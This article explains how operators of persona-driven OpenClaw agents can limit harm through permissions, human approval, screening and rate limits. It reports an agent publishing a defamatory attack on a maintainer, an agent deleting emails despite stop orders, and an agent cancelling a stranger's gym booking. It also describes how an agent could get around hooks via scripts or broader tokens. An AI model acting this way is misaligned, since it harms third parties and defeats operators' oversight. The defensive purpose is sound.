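# Limiting the harm a persona-driven AI agent can do: permissions, approval, screening and rate limits

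## What a persona-driven agent is, and where its actions can be stopped

A persona-driven agent is a computer program in which a language model acts in public as a set character. This character, called the persona, includes the name, opinions, manner and stated values that the model plays. On its own, a language model only continues text. The software around it, called the framework, turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, sending a message or publishing a web page. The person who sets up and runs the agent is its operator, who may be the only human involved if the agent is a hobbyist's.

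*OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, distinguishes such agents from chatbots because they are persistent. Each has its own workspace, files and memory, and keeps running even when no one is talking to it. OpenClaw, the framework the paper describes, is free software that one person can install. It connects a model to a computer and to chat services such as WhatsApp and Discord. Similar frameworks include Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, and ElizaOS.

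An agent like this can reach people who never asked to deal with it. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. One response to such cases is persona-level alignment, which means training the model or rewriting the persona so that the character behaves better. Another is to leave the character as it is and limit what it can do with action-layer safeguards. These are checks in software or on a platform, outside the model's text, that determine whether an action the model has chosen takes place.

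### The agent loop

Agents work in repeated passes. In OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the developers divide a run into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. Leaving out streaming, which concerns how output appears while the model is still producing it, a run goes like this:

1. A message arrives, or a timer goes off. OpenClaw has scheduled jobs and periodic "heartbeat" runs, so an agent can start work with nobody present.
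2. The framework assembles the context, which is everything the model will see on this pass: the framework's own instructions, the available tools, the persona file, the memory file and the conversation so far.
3. The framework sends the context to the model. The model returns plain text or a tool call, a structured request to use a particular tool with particular parameters (run this command, send this message to that channel).
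4. The framework checks that the parameters have the right form, executes the call and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again with the result in view. This repeats until the model produces a final reply, and the framework saves the record.

In a freeCodeCamp tutorial, the model likewise either replies in text or makes a tool call, which the framework intercepts. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* describes much the same cycle for Hermes Agent.

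The model only emits text, so there is always some code between its request and the resulting action, and that code can block the action. In OpenClaw, if a model prints a complete tool call as ordinary prose, the framework does not run it; at most, it prompts the model to resend the call in the proper form. If a call is cut off because the model hit its output limit, the framework never executes it.

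### The persona file

OpenClaw keeps the persona in SOUL.md, a page of ordinary English rather than the fields and values of a settings file. The default text, in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It also includes instructions to "have opinions" and to find things "amusing or boring".

On every turn, the framework copies this file into the context, along with MEMORY.md, a summary of what the agent has kept from earlier sessions, and several other files. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, it truncates any file longer than 12,000 characters by default, so the end of a very long persona may never reach the model.

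The agent may rewrite its own character. The default file closes with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." The file also includes a request to tell the user about any change, but that request is only another line the agent can edit. The persona running months later may therefore differ from the one the operator wrote, and the operator may not know who wrote which lines. In a post included in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainer Scott Shambaugh reports that Rathbun's operator could not tell when the line "Don't stand down" had entered the file.

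OpenClaw lets the model revise its character freely but protects some of its real settings. The tool that lets an agent edit the framework's configuration blocks changes to the settings that govern approval of shell commands. This doesn't rule out changing them by another route.

### One blog post, from the model to the public

Suppose a maintainer has rejected an agent's code, and on the next pass the model starts writing a blog post about him. The blog is a set of files on GitHub, a code-hosting site that publishes whatever the agent uploads. Someone can stop the post at five places: the model's training, the persona file, the framework, the credentials and network, and the platform that receives it.

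Training is the earliest point at which harm can be stopped, since a well-trained model may not write the attack. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* calls model choice the "first and cheapest layer" against a related danger, in which outsiders plant text to hijack an agent. It cites a 2026 contest of 272,000 attacks in which the success rate ran from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate the risk because the contest counted an attack only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. *Prompt injection* adds that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten state-of-the-art defences more than 80% of the time. The contest is also weak evidence of how models handle a bad persona, because the persona file comes from the operator, whose instructions the model should normally follow.

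The persona file can steer the model towards or away from attacking people. Training and the persona file are both persona-level, which means they work by changing what the model writes.

If the model requests the upload anyway, the request reaches the framework as a tool call, and the action layer begins. The framework may have no suitable tool. If it has one, the operator can attach a hook, a small program that runs just before the tool does. OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* describes one hook that can block a tool call or hold it for a person's approval, and another that can rewrite or cancel an outgoing chat message. An upload to GitHub would typically go through the command line and not a chat channel, so the message hook would presumably not run. Even the hook on tool calls might receive only the upload command, without the text of the post, if the model had saved that text to disk several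 calls earlier. The agent may also be able to send text out by routes other than a blog. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that agents with its message tool can by default send across conversations and across chat services.

Next, the upload command needs a valid GitHub key and a network route to GitHub. In OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the keys belong to the Gateway, the long-running process that manages the agent's connections. If the agent can't access a valid key, the upload fails however the model words its request.

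Network access can be restricted in a similar way. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine, and intercepts requests to any host that is not on an allowlist. But the default list in NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) includes GitHub and Telegram. The agent needs the listed hosts for its work, but a rule that lets it reach the code it is there to fix on GitHub also lets it reach a blog at the same address. NVIDIA leaves everything at the application level to OpenClaw, so this kind of network rule cannot replace a check on the tool call.

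The platform is the last point of control. GitHub can reject the upload, slow the account down or remove the page afterwards. It doesn't need the operator's consent, which matters when the operator is part of the problem.

### What "regardless of character" demands

A safeguard works regardless of character if it would still block the forbidden action after someone replaced SOUL.md with the most hostile persona possible and changed nothing else. Most personas are not hostile, but the test assumes the worst because a persona is editable text and nobody can fully predict how a model will respond to it. A limit that holds under the most hostile persona should also hold under milder ones.

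No part of the check can depend on the model's cooperation, so an approval request that shows the operator only the agent's own description of the post would fail. The agent must also be unable to alter the check, and the frameworks differ on this point. Hermes Agent's security policy states that "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system". OpenClaw's developers quote that sentence in a comparison of the two frameworks and answer that theirs enforces policy in code and can separate a trusted Gateway from the untrusted place where commands run.

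That answer depends largely on the word "can". In the simplest installation, the framework and the agent's shell run under the same user account. OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* gives an example of a custom policy, stored as a file in the operator's home directory, that the Gateway loads when it restarts. A hostile agent with an unrestricted shell under that account could presumably edit the file and restart the Gateway, so Hermes Agent's policy looks right about that set-up. The hook becomes a real obstacle once the shell runs in a sandbox that cannot reach the file.

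Limiting an agent's actions does not ensure that it behaves well within those limits. In the same example, when certain people make requests, the agent can use its message tool only to react, reply or open a thread. A hostile persona could still fill every reply with insults. The hook controls which actions take place, so the wording needs a separate check.

### Why "ask before posting" is not a safeguard

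OpenClaw's default persona file contains a caution: "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." Another version of the default, in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md*, has a similar caution about "external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)". This is good advice and probably prevents some bad posts, but it is not an action-layer safeguard. It is one instruction among thousands of other words in the context, and the agent asks first only if the model follows it. Otherwise, the framework receives a well-formed tool call and executes it, because no code enforces the instruction.

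OpenClaw's developers call the safety text in their own system prompt "advisory" and direct operators to other mechanisms for enforcement. They describe policy in code with the line "Denial is structural, not a request the model is asked to honor".

OpenClaw's persona guide reserves SOUL.md, the persona file, for voice and recommends AGENTS.md for operating rules. This matters in practice because when an agent starts helper agents for a larger task, they receive AGENTS.md but not SOUL.md, so a caution in SOUL.md never reaches them. However, a caution moved to AGENTS.md is still only a written instruction.

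In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails and kept going despite her messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer and killed its processes, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

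Yue thinks the large inbox triggered compaction, in which the framework condenses a context that has grown too long, and that her instruction was lost in the process. She was not sure this fully explained what happened. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. The agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but this is poor evidence because she had just restated the rule in her question.

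A line in SOUL.md would have survived compaction, because the framework reinserts that file on every turn, but it would still have been a request that the agent could fail to follow. The agent's remedy, writing the instruction into MEMORY.md as a "hard rule", was also only a request. A check in code on the delete command would have worked whichever explanation is right, provided the agent could not bypass it.

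### Four safeguards, and whose harm they prevent

Four kinds of safeguard apply to the action itself. Restricted permissions deny the agent access to any account, tool or recipient that its job does not require. Human approval holds a post or message until a person allows it. Outbound screening checks finished text for statements about named people before it is sent. Rate and timing limits cap the number of public actions in a given period and can add a delay so that someone can step in.

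An operator can install or remove all four checks. OpenClaw's developers say that operators can disable the enforcement "by design", and they describe approvals for shell commands as "guardrails for operator intent". The checks help when an agent is about to do something its operator would not want, but they don't stop an operator who wants the harm, since that person will approve the post or switch the check off.

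When an operator intends harm, the only remaining safeguards are those other people control, mainly the model's training and the receiving platform. Training is a weak safeguard because the operator can change models. Rathbun's operator switched between several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

It is hard to tell from outside whether harm was intended. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. He made these estimates without access to the agent's full logs. The 75% includes the case of an operator who writes a combative persona, does not want anyone hurt and does not pay much attention. Because the harm in that case is unintended, safeguards the operator controls could prevent it, but only if an operator this careless has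 them switched on.

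## Listing what the agent can do in public: the MJ Rathbun case

An operator can only guard against actions they know the agent can take, so they should first list its public actions, meaning any post, comment, message or other act that reaches people besides the operator. The list should start from the agent's accounts and tools, because a job description leaves too much out. MJ Rathbun's job was to fix bugs in scientific software, and an operator working from that description would probably not have listed publishing essays about named volunteers.

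### The pull request and the attack

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of its volunteer maintainers. In February 2026, Rathbun sent the project a pull request, which is a proposed code change that a maintainer can accept or close. The change swapped one function for faster equivalents.

Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's own blog dated 10 February, records the work like a programmer's diary. A script had replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and the project's automatic checks failed almost immediately because the script ignored differences in the shape of the data. The agent was therefore already using the blog routinely before the attack, so the attack needed no new tool or account.

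Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib's maintainers want a human behind every contribution who understands the change, and because he had written up this task as practice for newcomers. In his second post on the affair, Shambaugh adds that the maintainers later judged the speed gain too fragile and too dependent on the machine running the code, so they would not have merged the change from anyone.

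Rathbun responded with a piece of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to Shambaugh's first post, the agent had gone through his past contributions to build a charge of hypocrisy and had searched the wider internet for personal information about him. It claimed that he was insecure, felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as fact. It was roughly right that he had closed the request because an agent sent it. Anyone who looked up the GitHub discussion would have seen this confirmed, which probably made the invented motive easier to believe.

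The agent then posted a link to the attack on the closed pull request, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted. It also published a second post, whose lessons included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later apologized, but the attack stayed online.

Shambaugh's posts imply that the attack came less than about 8 hours after the pull request was closed, though he doesn't give the exact time. His forensic post uses the agent's GitHub records to reconstruct a continuous 59-hour run, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with activity at regular intervals day and night. The attack went up 8 hours into that run, and his fourth post places the pull request in the same run. An operator who checked on the agent once a day could have missed the whole exchange.

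Shambaugh was unusually well prepared for a target. He recognised the author as an AI agent, had already removed his details from data brokers, and could spend hours that same day drafting a reply. Even so, his impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and had to withdraw the article. Deleting the original post would not have undone any of this.

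### What the operator had set up

The operator came forward anonymously but did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days after the attack. Nobody has verified their account. Shambaugh quotes it at length in his fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

By this account, OpenClaw ran in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the operator's real one. The agent had its own accounts and worked through GitHub's command-line tool, which let it find projects, copy them, submit changes and reply to people. The operator told it to create scheduled jobs for almost everything and manage them itself.

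The operator also told Rathbun to build a website, blog often about its work and document its engagement on GitHub. Following that last instruction more or less meant posting about the people it dealt with. The operator wanted the posts for convenience: "This way I could just read what it was doing". The operator was therefore supervising the agent through a blog, and each post was already public by the time the operator could read it. A private log in place of the blog would have given the operator the same information and removed the most dangerous item from the inventory, without limiting the agent's coding work.

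The agent sometimes brought things to the operator first. When it mentioned a new comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor reviewed the post before it was published. They also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" is presumably missing, since the line comes between two denials. When the agent passed on the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it, "you should act more professional".

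The persona file they shared is a reworked version of OpenClaw's default. It replaces the default's opening about "becoming someone" with "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" A line headed "Don't stand down" reads, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." Another line instructs the agent to champion free speech. The file leaves out the default's caution about checking before public actions.

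Shambaugh finds the persona file remarkable mainly for how ordinary it is. It contains no elaborate tricks for getting a model past its training, and under the heading "The Only Real Rule" it forbids cruelty: "Don't be an asshole." If the operator's copy is genuine, the agent had that rule in its persona file when it published the attack. A matching copy, without the last several lines, later appeared on the agent's blog, but this is only modest evidence that the operator's copy is genuine, because the operator could also post to that blog.

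The sandbox seems to have kept the operator's personal data from leaking, as intended. It didn't protect Shambaugh, because Rathbun's work was sending things to GitHub, which the sandbox had to allow. The separate accounts also protected the operator by keeping their name off everything the agent published, so Shambaugh had nobody to complain to and had to ask publicly for the owner to come forward.

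### Did anyone tell it to attack?

Shambaugh gives odds and evidence for three explanations: an agent acting alone (75%), a directed attack (20%) and a human impostor (5%).

As evidence that the agent acted alone, he cites the unbroken 59 hours, the existing blog, and the speed of the work. He thinks no human could have done the research and written two posts of roughly 1,000 words each that quickly by hand. The posts read like model output, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a wandering style. The operator's statement also has curly apostrophes, as from a word processor, while the agent's are straight. Rathbun also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that no human was tidying up after the agent.

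The 75% covers both the careless operator described earlier and an agent that edited itself into a combative persona. Shambaugh expects the truth to lie between the two, because the misspelt lines sound human and other lines sound like a model.

The case that the operator directed the attack rests mostly on things nobody can check. The operator is anonymous, had a motive to play down their part and may have invented the whole account, including the persona file. They could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. They also waited six days to come forward, which does not look like remorse over an accident. Money is another possible motive, because someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within a couple of hours of the story going viral, although Shambaugh suspects this was the work of opportunists with no link to the operator.

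As evidence that a human may have been posing as the agent, he notes that no attack of this kind had happened before. He also cites an early Tsinghua University study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which attributed 54% of the activity there to humans pretending to be bots.

Much of the evidence in the first group shows only that software wrote and uploaded the text. That counts against a human impostor, but it barely helps distinguish an agent acting alone from one whose operator had typed a single sentence of instruction. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, objects that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The apology and the lack of further attacks are relevant to this question, though a frightened operator could have ordered both. So 75% seems a reasonable but uncertain guess. The logs could settle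 the question, but the operator has them and has the most reason to withhold them.

The inventory comes out the same either way. Rathbun's accounts could publish an attack on a named person, whoever had the idea.

### The inventory

An operator can build the list by going through every account, key and tool the agent has and noting what it can send with each one and who would see it. Scheduled jobs belong on the list too, including those the agent creates for itself, because they determine when it acts and whether anyone is awake at the time. For Rathbun, the list has four rows.

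| Public action | Audience | Possible harm to a named person | Reversibility | Safeguard that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | The project's maintainers and anyone who visits its page | Usually just wasted time for the volunteer who reviews it | High: a maintainer can close it, though the time is gone | Permission to submit only to listed projects |
| Comment | Everyone following the discussion, often the person's colleagues | An accusation in front of people they work with, or a link to something worse | Partial: maintainers can hide it, but some people will have read it | Approval before sending, or screening for names and links |
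| Blog post | Anyone, including employers, journalists and other AI systems | Damage to reputation, exposure of personal details, false claims that others repeat | Low: the operator can delete the page but not the copies or the coverage | No permission to publish; otherwise approval, screening, or a delay long enough for the operator to read it |
| Message | The recipient | Threats, blackmail or harassment that no bystander sees | None once the recipient has read it | An allowlist of recipients, or approval before sending |

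The last column assumes an operator who wanted to prevent the harm.

Shambaugh's account doesn't describe Rathbun sending a private message to anyone except its operator. The inventory still has a row for private messages because it should cover everything the agent's accounts allow, whether or not the agent has done it yet. Shambaugh worries about an agent that finds evidence of someone's affair and texts them a demand for $10,000. No maintainer could hide that message, and the victim would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

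The first three rows all depended on GitHub's command-line tool, which Rathbun used to submit the code, post the comment and publish the blog. An operator who thought of it only as a tool for pull requests would have counted one public action instead of three. Removing the tool would have prevented the attack but also ended the project, so the rows need separate treatment.

The agent's public channels deserve different amounts of safeguarding. Its purpose was to submit pull requests, and a bad one mostly wastes some of a maintainer's time. The blog had the widest audience and did the most lasting damage, and the agent could have fixed bugs without it. An operator with only one evening to work on safeguards should spend it on the blog.

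A cap on the number of posts isn't in the table because it wouldn't have helped much. The damage came from a single post, and judging by the dates on the blog, even a limit of one a day would have allowed it.

Removing a page that attacks someone can also destroy that person's evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub's staff not to delete the agent's account because he wanted a public record of what had happened. The account was no longer active by the time he published his fourth post. An operator who takes down such a page should keep a copy.

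### Harm without any published text

All four rows involve text that somebody reads, but an August 2026 report from Australia described an OpenClaw agent that harmed a stranger without publishing anything.

Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* gives the fullest version. A man identified only as Andrew asked his agent to book his morning gym classes. The agent found a way around the gym's booking limits and reserved places months ahead. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking software did not check whose reservation a customer was cancelling. It tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on the list, then told Andrew, "So, you've moved from #4 to #3 already." When he asked it to put the other person back, it replied that it couldn't.

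Many outlets carried the story, but they all drew on Andrew's account, which ABC News, the Australian broadcaster's news service, published on 10 August. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, cites ABC for the events and reports no investigation of its own, so it isn't independent confirmation (ASD, 2026). Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* hedges nearly every claim, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) presents the incident as fact and calls it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

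No one who could confirm the account has done so. Anthropic, whose Claude model reportedly powered the agent, declined to comment, and the company behind the gym software told reporters it doesn't discuss specific security matters, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, which made many readers suspicious. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, called the case "pretty fun" and told Information Age that any similar framework could do the same, but he had no inside knowledge. He also said the exact model was unspecified, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists it as Claude Opus 4.6.

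Beyond Andrew's word, there is part of his conversation with the agent, which ABC published, although a screenshot of a chat is easy to fake. The flaw is also technically plausible, since missing permission checks are common in web software. The story is credible enough to show an operator what to look for, but it is still a reported claim, and it can't show how often such things happen.

The accounts also differ on how much Andrew asked for. Entrepreneur calls the agent's next step "completely unprompted" and then reports that Andrew had asked whether he could move up the list. The agent got him a better place by a method he had not considered, and it didn't have to be hostile, or even rude, to do that.

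If the story is true, it adds a fifth row to the inventory, for changing a record that belongs to someone else. This action has no audience, and the person removed may never learn why they lost their place. Andrew's agent could not reverse the change, but the gym's staff perhaps could.

Screening would not have caught the cancellation request, because such a request need not say anything about anyone. A list of permitted websites would have let it through, since the agent was supposed to use the gym's booking system. The surest fix was for the gym's software to stop one customer from cancelling another's place, which would have blocked the agent whatever Andrew had installed. Andrew could have permitted only bookings and cancellations in his own name, or had the framework hold every request that changed a reservation until he approved it.

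ASD recommends human review of agent actions, particularly where they may involve third-party services or other users, which fits this case well. Its advice that individuals use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is harder to apply. Booking a gym class sounds very low-risk, but the risk came from what the booking system would accept. An operator filling in the fifth row therefore has to consider what the agent could change in each service, including changes no honest customer would try to make.

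## Restricting accounts, tools and recipients

Permissions determine in advance what the agent can do, so nobody has to be watching when it acts or judge whether a particular post is fair. If Rathbun had been unable to publish a web page, the wording of its essay and the operator's absence would have mattered much less.

Security engineers call the underlying rule least privilege. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) defines it as giving an agent only the minimum authority, resources and scope of action that its current task requires, and keeping those limits in place even when the agent meets unexpected input or only partly understands the user. The paper is a design proposal with no experiments, but it covers the case that matters most for personas, in which the agent does damage by widening its own task, without any outside attacker. One agent's move from fixing bugs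 to writing an essay about a maintainer looks like an example, if its operator's account is right.

An operator can set limits at several points, from the tool descriptions the model receives to the internet hosts the machine can reach. Limits on tools are usually the easiest to set up and to get around.

### Tools and the actions inside them

The simplest restriction is to leave a tool out, since a call to a tool that isn't installed fails. A framework can also offer a tool but refuse some calls to it. OpenClaw does this with a hook on tool calls, which can't add a tool that the framework left out.

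OpenClaw's example policy, for a maintenance agent on the chat service Discord, does this according to who is asking:

- The owner can have the agent use every tool.
- Listed maintainers can have it read files, search the web, fetch pages, check the session's status and use the message tool, but only for reactions, replies and threads.
- Everyone else gets nothing.

The policy permits only what it lists, so it would block any message action that OpenClaw's developers add later. A list of forbidden actions would let the new action through.

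This policy would work badly for an agent like Rathbun. The code lets the owner's requests through before it checks anything else, so the policy puts no limits on what the agent does when its owner types "you respond, dont ask me". Scheduled jobs may have no requester, and the example refuses such runs, although OpenClaw's developers tell operators to decide for themselves how to handle them. Rathbun's operator had told it to run almost everything through scheduled jobs, so the unchanged policy would probably have stopped most of its work. Exempting those jobs would have removed most of the protection. An agent that works unattended needs one short list that applies to every run, including those started by its owner or by a schedule.

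### Recipients

A list of permitted actions does not restrict who receives them. The hook receives the parameters of each call, so an operator could add a few lines of code that compare the destination with a list of permitted people and channels. The hook should refuse any call with no readable destination. OpenClaw's developers likewise advise refusing a request when information about who made it is missing. They also warn that user and role identifiers are specific to one chat service, so the example ties each list to a particular service and account.

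Recipient lists suit private messages, because most agents need to write to only a few people. Such a list would stop the blackmail text that Shambaugh worries about if the agent had no other way to send it. Recipient lists do less for public posts, since allowing a channel lets the agent reach everyone who reads it. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is a list of repositories, the online stores that hold each project's code, but the framework can't reliably enforce that list once the agent has a command line.

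### The shell gap

These rules apply only to calls to particular tools. Many agents also have a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the model writes (OpenClaw calls it exec). An agent with a general shell and a stored credential can publish without using the message tool, so the rules on that tool don't apply. Rathbun published its attack through GitHub's command-line program, so limiting the message tool to emoji reactions would not have prevented it.

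The maintainers' list in OpenClaw's example leaves out exec, and the developers advise adding it only where the sandbox and approval policy make that safe. That's sound advice for a chat agent, but a coding agent can hardly work without a shell because it has to run the code it changes.

A hook that reads each shell command and blocks the ones that look like publishing would catch an agent that doesn't try to get round it, which probably describes most agents. But an agent with a hostile persona can defeat the hook by running the forbidden command from a script, so that the hook receives only a file name, or by contacting GitHub through a few lines of Python. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in their survey of attacks and defences, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, note that one OpenClaw defence based on pattern rules still missed some encoded commands.

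The limit therefore has to sit on the credential or the network, since every upload to GitHub needs both.

Cursor, a commercial coding tool, ran into an example of this by accident. Its cloud agents work in a sandbox with GitHub's command-line program and a token, a string of characters that the program presents to GitHub in place of a password. In *Cloud Agent gh/git token missing issues:write*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users complain that the agent can upload code but can't write issues, GitHub's name for discussion threads about bugs and requests. The agents had the program they needed to write issues, and users wanted them to do it, but the attempts failed because the token lacked the permission.

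Users can easily bypass such a limit. *Cursor GH app doesn't seem to have the correct permissions*, another thread on the forum, recommends that they create their own token with the missing permissions and store it in the agent's settings. The command-line program then uses that token instead of the limited one. Any broader credential the shell can reach has the same effect, so an operator has to search the machine for others. Wang and colleagues list configuration files, cache directories and the memory of running programs as places that can contain credentials.

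### A token for three repositories

GitHub has two kinds of personal access token. A classic token can access every repository in the account, and every repository its organisations let the account use. A fine-grained token covers repositories belonging to one owner, and its creator can limit it to particular repositories and permissions. Neither kind can do more than the account that created it, so giving the agent its own account with few memberships limits what either token can do.

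Suppose an agent's job is to open pull requests in three repositories. All three belong to one organisation, and the agent's account is a member. Following GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the operator would fill in the form roughly like this:

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | The organisation | The token then reaches nothing that anyone else owns, apart from reading public repositories |
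| Repository access | Only the three repositories | The agent can't submit code to a fourth |
| Contents | Read and write | The agent has to upload its change to a branch, a separate line of work within the repository |
| Pull requests | Read and write | The agent has to open the request |
| Workflows | No access | Workflow files make GitHub's own servers run programs, outside the operator's sandbox |
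| Issues, Administration and other optional permissions | No access | The job doesn't need them |
| Expiration | 30 days or less | A forgotten token stops working |

GitHub's template for this job, "Update code and open a pull request", also enables write access to workflows. In the template's description, GitHub advises removing that permission if it isn't needed, and the operator should remove it here.

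Making the organisation the resource owner also prevents the token from having account permissions, such as the one for posting gists (snippets of text on pages of their own). Those permissions are available only when the token's creator is also the resource owner. If the operator personally owned the three repositories, the agent's account would be only a collaborator, and fine-grained tokens don't work for collaborators. The operator would then have to issue the token from their own account, and the agent would post under the operator's name.

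With this token, the agent can't upload a post to a blog in its personal account, however the model words the command. Quite a lot of harm remains possible inside the three repositories:

- **Hostile comments.** GitHub accepts either the Issues or the Pull requests permission for posting a comment, so the agent can't have permission to open pull requests without also being able to comment. Each comment sends out notifications.
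- **Hostile pull requests.** In GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests*, the request that opens a pull request has a free-text title and body. Even if GitHub split off commenting, a model could put its accusation there.
- **Damage to the repository.** Write access to Contents covers more than the agent's own branch. Unless the repository has a rule protecting its main branch, the agent can change the published code directly. If one of the repositories also feeds a website, the agent may be able to publish a page on it.
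- **Research on people.** Every fine-grained token can read all public repositories. The agent can still go through a maintainer's past contributions, as Rathbun did.

Leaving out the Issues permission may also fail to stop an agent from opening issues in public repositories. In *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, a thread on GitHub's community forum, a user reports opening an issue in an organisation's public repository with a token that had only read access to issues. Two other people describe the same behaviour, and one of them thinks any access to the repository is enough. They attribute it to GitHub letting anyone open issues in a public repository. The only official-looking reply is a form message thanking the user for the feedback, so GitHub hasn't confirmed any of this. An operator can check in a minute by trying to open an issue with the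 new token.

### Other people's projects

The three-repository token works only if the agent's account is a member of the organisation. Rathbun sent code to strangers' projects, which a fine-grained token can't do. GitHub says it plans to let these tokens contribute to public repositories where the user isn't a member, but gives no date. Until then, such an agent needs a classic token, which also gives it access to every repository in its own account, including any blog. Moving the blog to a different account would help a little, but an agent with a classic token could probably create a new repository and start another blog there.

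An operator can get round this by dividing the work. The agent gets a fine-grained token for its own copy of the project and uploads its change there, and the operator opens the pull request from a browser. This is secure but rather tedious, and it means a human approves every contribution. Alternatively, the operator could keep the classic token in a small program outside the sandbox. The agent would send the program a project name and a branch, and the program would check that the project is on an approved list, then open the pull request with a fixed title and description. The fixed wording would also stop the agent from putting accusations in the description, though it could still put them in the code. The operator would have to write and maintain this program themselves.

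### Network allowlists

A GitHub token limits only what the agent can do on GitHub. A network allowlist containing just the hosts that the work needs stops the agent from opening an account with another blogging service.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw sandbox enforces such a list. According to NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026), when the sandbox blocks a connection, it shows the operator the host, the port (a number that usually indicates the type of connection) and the program that made the attempt. If the operator allows the connection, the approval lasts through restarts until the operator destroys and recreates the sandbox. An operator who never does this will gradually accumulate permitted hosts, including any they allowed in a hurry. The source is a short page from the vendor and reports no test of how well the blocking works.

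Filtering by host name is also coarse. In GitHub's API, requests to open a pull request and to post a comment both go to api.github.com. The rest of the address differs, ending in "pulls" for a pull request and "comments" for a comment, but encryption hides that part from an ordinary network filter. A filter that decrypts the traffic could distinguish the two, but if it allowed pull requests, it would still have to let their text through.

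### Credentials for one task

Permissions often stay valid after the reason for granting them has gone. Wang and colleagues describe access that a user grants once and that lasts across sessions, so the agent can use it for things the user never expected. They propose tying each token or approval to a specific task, with a defined scope and an expiry, and checking every request against that task. In their example, a short-lived token for reading files in task T1 doesn't work in task T2. If the agent needs similar access later, it has to request it again.

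Under this approach, Rathbun would have had a credential for one change to Matplotlib, and it would have stopped working when a maintainer closed the pull request. The attack came afterwards, so the agent would have had no valid credential to publish it with. Expiry alone would not have been enough, because the shortest lifetime in GitHub's token template is one day and the attack apparently followed the rejection within about eight hours.

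Some tools for finer restrictions exist. GitHub Apps give software its own identity, and GitHub recommends them over personal tokens for long-lived integrations. The "Repository creation" permission for apps is separate from the much broader "Administration" permission, and an agent that only fixes existing code needs neither. One of GitHub's example workflows creates an app token that can write issues and passes it only to the step that posts a comment. In OpenClaw, a plugin can add environment variables to shell commands and identify each command's session, so it could presumably supply a token in one session and withhold it in others. Every command in the session with the token could still read it. This would partly follow Li and colleagues' recommendation to keep secrets out of the agent's reach by default and expose them only when necessary.

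Deciding where a task ends is harder than issuing the token. "Open a pull request for this bug" has a clear end, but "fix bugs in scientific software and write about it" doesn't, and an agent with the second job could argue that answering a critic is part of it. If the model decides what the task includes, its persona influences its own limits, and the safeguard then depends on which character the model is playing. Li and colleagues consider it an open research problem to turn a vague request into limited permissions that keep the agent useful without giving it broad access. Neither paper tests a solution.

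### What the restrictions cost

Every restriction rules out some uses of an agent. In the *Cloud Agent gh/git token missing issues:write* thread, one user calls the cloud agent "kinda useless" without the missing permission, and another calls its absence a dealbreaker. These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, and Cursor had told them they had the missing feature. Operators who had chosen the limit themselves might mind it less. Wang and colleagues, discussing the AgentDojo benchmark, also note that limiting an agent's tools as a defence can make the agent less useful.

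Many operators want open-ended autonomy. Rathbun's operator wanted the agent to find its own projects, manage its own schedule and keep a public diary. Restricting it to three repositories would have made the experiment different and duller, and the operator might well have refused. Taking away only the blog would not have affected the agent's coding work.

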